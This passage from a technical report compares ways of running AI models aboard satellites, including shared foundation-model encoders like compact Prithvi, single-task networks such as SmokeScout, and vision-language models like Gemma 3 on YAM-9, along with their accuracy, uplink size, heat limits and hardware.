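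On balance, JigonGPT has the stronger claim to be the first foundation model in orbit for interpreting satellite images. Prithvi has the stronger claim if "geospatial foundation model" means a general encoder trained on images of the Earth, as it does for NASA and most researchers in the field. Even then, NASA should have claimed only the first documented run, because nobody outside the Chinese institutes can rule out that one of their models was trained similarly.

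The claim also has to leave out satellites and new images, because Prithvi ran on the space station and analysed stored images. Any first for analysing new images would more likely go to Zhejiang Lab. The caption under NASA's main photograph is much safer than the headline. It describes the event as the first time a NASA geospatial foundation model had reached a platform aboard the space station, and none of the rival models affects that claim.

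New evidence could still change which model counts as the first geospatial foundation model to run in orbit. Prithvi would lose that claim if the Institute of Computing Technology showed that it had trained JigonGPT's image encoder on a broad collection of satellite images, and also published outputs from early 2025. A dated log from AI-eXpress could show that TerraMind ran there before Prithvi ran in orbit, but Du and colleagues would also have to publish the date of their own run to confirm the order.

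## How it compares with small single-task networks and vision-language models

Satellites can use three main designs to analyse images in orbit. They can carry a separate small network for each task, a shared encoder with several heads (like compact Prithvi), or a vision-language model, which answers text questions about an image in text. Engineers have run all three in orbit, but there appears to be no published test of them on the same images and hardware.

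| | Small network for each task | Shared encoder with heads | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size on board, 16-bit weights | About 0.5 to 47 MB per task | 37 MB, plus 0.25 to 5.5 MB per task | Usually several gigabytes |
| Sent up for a new task | A whole network | A head | A sentence or two |
| New labelled images | Usually many | Fewer | None, if the model already copes with the task |
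| Output | A label or a map | A label or a map | Mostly text |

### What a shared encoder offers

A shared encoder can reduce the labels and uplink needed, as Du and colleagues argue, and it also makes the software easier to test. Engineers can convert a frozen encoder for the satellite's chip and check it once, whereas they have to convert and check each separate network. Adding a new head also can't alter the results of the heads already in use.

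The drawback of sharing one encoder is that every product depends on the same weights. If radiation corrupts them, the cloud labels and the flood maps may both go wrong. Upgrading the encoder also takes a lot of work, because the new embeddings will differ from the old ones and engineers will have to retrain every head.

### Single-task networks in orbit

Φ-sat-1, which ESA launched in 2020, was the first mission to run a deep neural network on a space-qualified AI chip, according to Du and colleagues. The chip was a Myriad-2, the same type as in Kanyini's camera, and the network only discarded cloudy images. ESA planned several applications for the next satellite, Φsat-2, including ship tracking, image compression and wildfire detection. Du and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that Φsat-2 had not yet demonstrated them.

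Later missions made the networks easier to change. On ION-SCV 003, the D-Orbit spacecraft for which Mateo-Garcia and colleagues compared flood networks, operators downloaded images, labelled them, retrained the network on the ground and uploaded the new weights. ION-SCV 004 and the SONATE-2 satellite trained networks on board, using preloaded images from earlier missions.

SpIRIT, a six-unit satellite like Kanyini, has since adapted a cloud detector in flight using images it had just taken. *Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT* (Joukhadar, 2026) describes a method that avoids sending new weights up or routinely sending training images down. People on the ground send up labels based on small amounts of data, and the satellite retrains the network. This weakens one argument for a shared encoder, because a single-task network that can be retrained on board needs very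 little uplink to adjust to a new camera, although a different task still requires a different network.

A satellite that uses single-task networks can still do many jobs. CogniSAT-6 has run more than 20 applications on board, including flood detection, land cover classification and volcano monitoring. It also schedules its own work and can send results to the ground through other satellites, which shortens the wait for a ground station. At about 20 tasks, compact Prithvi would begin to need less uplink than separate networks as small as the cloud network on Φ-sat-1. So an operator with an unusually varied mission might use about the same uplink either way, and would need another reason to choose the shared encoder.

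### SmokeScout

SmokeScout, a small smoke detector once intended for Kanyini, is the closest single-task counterpart to compact Prithvi. SmartSat CRC funded it, and like Prithvi, it first ran in orbit on a space station computer with no camera.

Stefan Peters of Adelaide University led the project, with partners at Swinburne University of Technology. The team first used simulated images from a HyperScout-2, the camera model on Kanyini, to test whether a smoke detector could work within a small satellite's limits. Optics & Photonics News' *Space-Based Detection of Wildfire Smoke* (2024) described the published results as a dry run before Kanyini's launch. A second project measured the network's accuracy, speed and power use on engineering hardware. Kanyini then supplied real images for training, including one of a burn scar at Mount Remarkable in South Australia.

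Smoke is a useful sign of fire because it spreads. Andrew Barton of SmartSat said in Innovation Places' *From invention to impact* (2026) that a fire a few metres wide produces a substantial plume. In Kanyini's images, where a pixel is 75 metres wide, the flames of such a fire would fill well under 1% of a pixel, while the plume could cover many pixels.

The developers trained SmokeScout on images labelled only "smoke" or "no smoke", which takes much less work than outlining the smoke by hand. The network still produces a simple map of the smoke as well as an alert. SmartSat CRC does not name the method, but one common way to get a map from such labels is to find the parts of the image that most raised the "smoke" score.

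#### How much time it might save

In a case study of the Coorong, a coastal region of South Australia, the team modelled an alert that would take under 14 minutes. Processing on the ground typically takes 20 to 30 minutes after the images arrive, according to SmartSat CRC. On those figures, SmokeScout would cut the time by 30% to 53%, which is consistent with the cut of up to 50% that Innovation Places reports from simulations.

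This is far less than the 500-fold improvement SASIC had described for the planned Kanyini project. The 500-fold figure may refer only to the computing step. The modelled figure leaves out the time images spend waiting for a downlink, so the real saving could be greater than half.

#### The move to YAM-6

From January 2026, the team used Loft Orbital's satellite YAM-6 to photograph active bushfires. They collected 30 images and trained the network on the 15 that were cloud-free and showed clear smoke. They also had to calibrate the satellite's hyperspectral camera to turn its raw readings into reliable measurements. SmokeScout therefore needed much the same adaptation to a new camera as compact Prithvi did for Kanyini.

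The network reached YAM-6 in mid-June 2026. It can process an input in under a third of a second on a basic onboard processor, and SmartSat says it matches the accuracy of far larger systems. However, SmartSat gives no accuracy score or count of false alarms or missed fires. It has published one YAM-6 scene with an alarm marked on it, but does not say whether the network was trained on that scene.

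The full test was due between July and September, when YAM-6 would watch for real wildfires, run the detector and send alerts to the ground. The team planned to present the results in Hobart in November. By early December 2026, no results from these trials appeared to be public. The developers were also looking for money to run SmokeScout continuously on a group of satellites. Barton said a large enough group could find fires within a few minutes of ignition.

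#### Why its speed says little about Prithvi's

SmokeScout's run time of a third of a second is about one-sixteenth of the 5.35 seconds compact Prithvi took to check a tile for cloud. But the two times come from different hardware, and SmartSat does not give the size of SmokeScout's input, so one run might cover more ground than a Prithvi tile, or much less.

The processor could account for the whole difference. Compact Prithvi's encoder needs 4.2 billion multiplications per tile, so a processor that performed 13 billion a second would finish a tile in a third of a second. The Myriad-2 performed about 0.8 billion a second. Running both networks on the same computer with the same images would show whether the processor explains the difference.

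### The comparison missing from the preprint

Du and colleagues compared compact Prithvi only with other versions of Prithvi and with an untrained network of the same design. They didn't compare it with a small network built for one task, which most operators would otherwise use, so their results don't show that it maps clouds or floods better than a good U-Net a fraction of its size.

The team had nearly everything it needed to test Prithvi against a small U-Net. It could have trained the U-Net on the same Sentinel-2 images as the task heads, retrained it on the same Kanyini scenes, and run it on the copy of Kanyini's camera. Zilberstein and colleagues tested small U-Nets for cloud detection with other cameras and scenes, so we can't use their scores to rank the two designs, but the scores are good enough to make a small U-Net a serious competitor.

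### Labels decide much of the contest

On the ground, the full-size Prithvi had its largest advantage over U-Net when labels were scarce. In NASA's coastal test, it led U-Net by 13 points of water IoU with 5% of the labels but trailed by 3 points with all of them.

These figures allow a rough estimate of where the two networks would draw level. Suppose Prithvi's lead shrinks by the same amount each time the number of labels doubles. Going from 5% to 100% of the labels is a factor of 20, and the lead has to fall by 13 of the total 16 points to reach zero. The crossover is then at

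$$5\% \times 20^{13/16} \approx 57\%$$

of the labels. Two points are too few to fix the shape of the curve, and another task would have a different crossover. Compact Prithvi could also differ from the full model, since it has fewer weights and no shortwave infrared. Still, the pattern matches the team's flood results on Kanyini, where the network trained from scratch caught up only when it had all the labels.

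An ordinary network can also start from pretrained weights. Simumba and colleagues found that ConvNeXt, pretrained on everyday photographs, ranked ahead of Prithvi on their core datasets, but only when they retrained all of each model's weights. Lehmann and colleagues kept the encoders frozen, as in the Adelaide work, and found that Prithvi beat ResNet-50, a smaller network pretrained on photographs.

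A shared encoder is therefore most attractive to an operator in the first months of a mission, when a new camera has produced few images and few of them are labelled. Once more images are labelled, the operator could train small networks for the most important tasks and keep the encoder for the rest.

### Asking a satellite in words

With a vision-language model, an operator can specify a new task without training anything. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns them into lists of numbers, much as Prithvi does. A language model then processes these lists together with the words of the question and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, going through its weights again for each token.

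On 16 April 2026, the satellite YAM-9 ran Gemma 3, a vision-language model, on new images of the Earth. Google DeepMind had released Gemma 3 for laptops and other small machines. Loft Orbital launched YAM-9 on 28 November 2025 with four networked computers, according to its *YAM-9* (2025). The hardware includes an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer with a graphics processor.

A team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, led by Juan Delfa Victoria, built the software around Gemma 3 and called it NAVI-Orbital. The engineers left the model unchanged but cut down the libraries and memory the package needed, Fernholz reports. One part of the software coordinates the work, another classifies and describes each image, and a third answers follow-up questions. For example, the researchers asked the model to pick out places where natural land meets human development and to identify infrastructure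 around railway hubs.

Changing a vision-language model's task means sending up a new prompt. A 200-character prompt is about 200 bytes, less than a thousandth of the size of compact Prithvi's smallest head. Someone who knows nothing about training networks could write the prompt.

#### What the tests measured

*NAVI-Orbital* (2026), the project's paper, reports its main accuracy figure from a test on the ground. The model sorted 7,960 pictures from AID, a public collection of aerial images, into types of scene such as beaches, mountains, farmland and residential areas, and got 88.16% right. Naming the main subject of a picture is much easier than marking where a flood ends.

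There is less evidence from orbit. Nield (2026) reports in *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* that the team had made only two live captures by July. Even if the model described both correctly, that would reveal little about its error rate, because a model that is right only half the time would still get both right in a quarter of such trials.

The run still went further than Prithvi's in that the satellite both took the pictures and analysed them. The images were uncorrected, and Gemma 3 had not been retrained for the camera, whereas compact Prithvi's cloud head failed badly on Kanyini's images until the team retrained it. A model trained on a huge variety of pictures may well cope better with an unfamiliar camera, but two captures are too few to establish that.

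#### Du's forecast

YAM-9 did something close to Du's suggestion of conversations with satellites, without Prithvi, three weeks before NASA published the suggestion. The YAM-9 run became widely known only in June.

The two kinds of model could still work together, though neither team has announced such a system. A language model could take a request such as "map any new flooding along this river", choose the flood head, and summarise the map that compact Prithvi produces. The operator would then get measured areas as well as a conversational interface.

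#### Where words fall short

A map is more useful than a sentence to a rescue service that needs to know which roads are under water. Compact Prithvi labels each of a tile's 50,176 pixels separately. It also uses near infrared, while Gemma 3 takes ordinary three-colour images as input.

*OmniEarth* (2026) tested 19 general vision-language models on satellite images and found persistent weaknesses in fine detail, reasoning and robustness. The benchmark covers 28 kinds of task, including counting, locating and outlining objects and following changes over time. It has 9,295 images and 44,210 human-checked instructions.

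Some models can outline objects from a written prompt, which narrows the gap with Prithvi. In *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision–Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection*, Welsh, Putane and colleagues (2026) tested one, SAM3, on 129 pictures of satellites it had not seen before. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. An outline counted as correct if its IoU with the true shape was at least 0.5. SAM3 scored 0.64 for spacecraft bodies and 0.60 for solar panels, but only 0.22 for antennas and 0.08 for thrusters.

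In trials on a separate set of pictures, the score for spacecraft bodies rose from 0.267 to 0.485 when Welsh and colleagues described the part's shape in the prompt as well as naming it. An operator would therefore need labelled images to test which wording works, even though the model needs none for training. The pictures showed spacecraft rather than the Earth, but small targets are just as common in satellite images.

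Specialised training can help a language-guided model compete with single-task networks. In *VISO*, Wang and Qiu (2025) built one to find objects in satellite images. On objects it had not been trained to find, it scored 34.1% higher in average precision than the best general vision-language models and needed one twenty-seventh of the computing. With training on the target objects, it beat specialist detectors by 2.3%. Skipping the parts of an image unrelated to the request increased the number of images it processed per second by a factor of 2.8 to 4.8 on the type of graphics processor that satellites carry.

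### Heat and interrupted answers

Vision-language models also put a heavier load on the satellite. In *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-VL, a model with 2 billion weights, on two satellites in low orbit. The model took about 22 seconds per image, so a typical three-minute session was long enough for only eight. On one satellite, running the model heated the computer's enclosure from 45 °C to 55 °C in 48 seconds, enough time for two images, and the satellite cut the power.

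An interruption can erase the model's unfinished work, which is kept in memory that loses its contents without power. Huang and colleagues wrote software called OrbitWeaver that saves some of this work to permanent storage and resumes from it after a restart. Saving everything after each new token would more than double the running time. If the software saved only the words written so far, saving would take almost no time, but the model would then need more than 50 seconds to rebuild the rest. OrbitWeaver therefore saves the results in batches, at different points for each of the model's three stages.

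On copies of the satellites' computers, the system finished requests up to four times as fast as earlier methods. In a 72-hour trial in orbit, it kept its progress through repeated shutdowns.

Compact Prithvi also overheated its computer on the space station, but its work is much easier to resume. It processes each tile separately, so if the software saves each result as it finishes, a shutdown loses at most one tile's work, which would have been less than six seconds on the copy of Kanyini's camera.

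### What newer chips change

The Adelaide team compressed Prithvi for a camera with 2 gigabytes of memory and an ageing AI chip. Many newer satellites have far more capable hardware. Planet Labs, which runs the largest fleet of Earth-imaging satellites, has put the Jetson AGX Orin chip on its Pelican satellites and plans to use the newer Jetson Thor on its next series, according to NVIDIA (2026).

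Prithvi tiny has 5 million weights and needs roughly 1.2 billion multiplications to process a tile of 224 by 224 pixels. If McKay's figure of 329 tiles a second on Unibap's iX10 computer refers to tiles of that size, the iX10 performed about 0.4 trillion multiplications a second, some 500 times the rate of the Myriad-2. The table shows how long the encoder would take at each rate to process one Kanyini scene of 88 tiles.

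| Encoder | Multiplications per tile | Time per scene, Myriad-2 | Time per scene, iX10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Prithvi (300M) | 62 billion | Nearly 2 hours | About 14 seconds |
| Compact Prithvi | 4.2 billion | About 8 minutes | About 1 second |

These times assume that larger networks use the chip as efficiently as Prithvi tiny does, and they leave out the heads and image preparation. But they suggest that the original Prithvi would be fast enough for most purposes on a modern satellite computer. Its encoder takes up 579 megabytes at 16 bits, which would fit easily in the 8 gigabytes of memory on a Jetson Orin Nano, one of the smaller Jetson computers.

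Compression would still reduce energy use and heat on any chip and shorten the upload. An operator with spare power might prefer a larger encoder, especially if the camera records shortwave infrared, which the full six-band model can use. On the Adelaide team's own tasks, though, the original model was hardly more accurate than compact Prithvi, despite needing more computing.

Better hardware helps vision-language models more, because older satellite computers had too little memory to hold them. Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma* describes tests in which a small version of Gemma 4 used about 4 gigabytes of memory on a Jetson Orin Nano, even with each weight stored in roughly 4 bits. That is twice as much memory as Kanyini's onboard computer has. The processor drew about 11 watts while the model ran, compared with 4 when idle.

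An operator with a powerful chip does not have to run a large model on it. Fernholz reports that Planet has been using its Jetson processors for simpler object detection while it researches other uses, including vision-language models.

A few companies are planning far larger computers in orbit. Google's Suncatcher satellite has run Gemma 4 and sent back a haiku (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*). On 1 December 2026, Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin data-centre computer redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). Each one would hold 72 graphics processors, enough to run any version of Prithvi without compression. But a camera satellite would first have to send its images there, so a small onboard model would still be useful where the link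 between the two satellites was too slow for full scenes.
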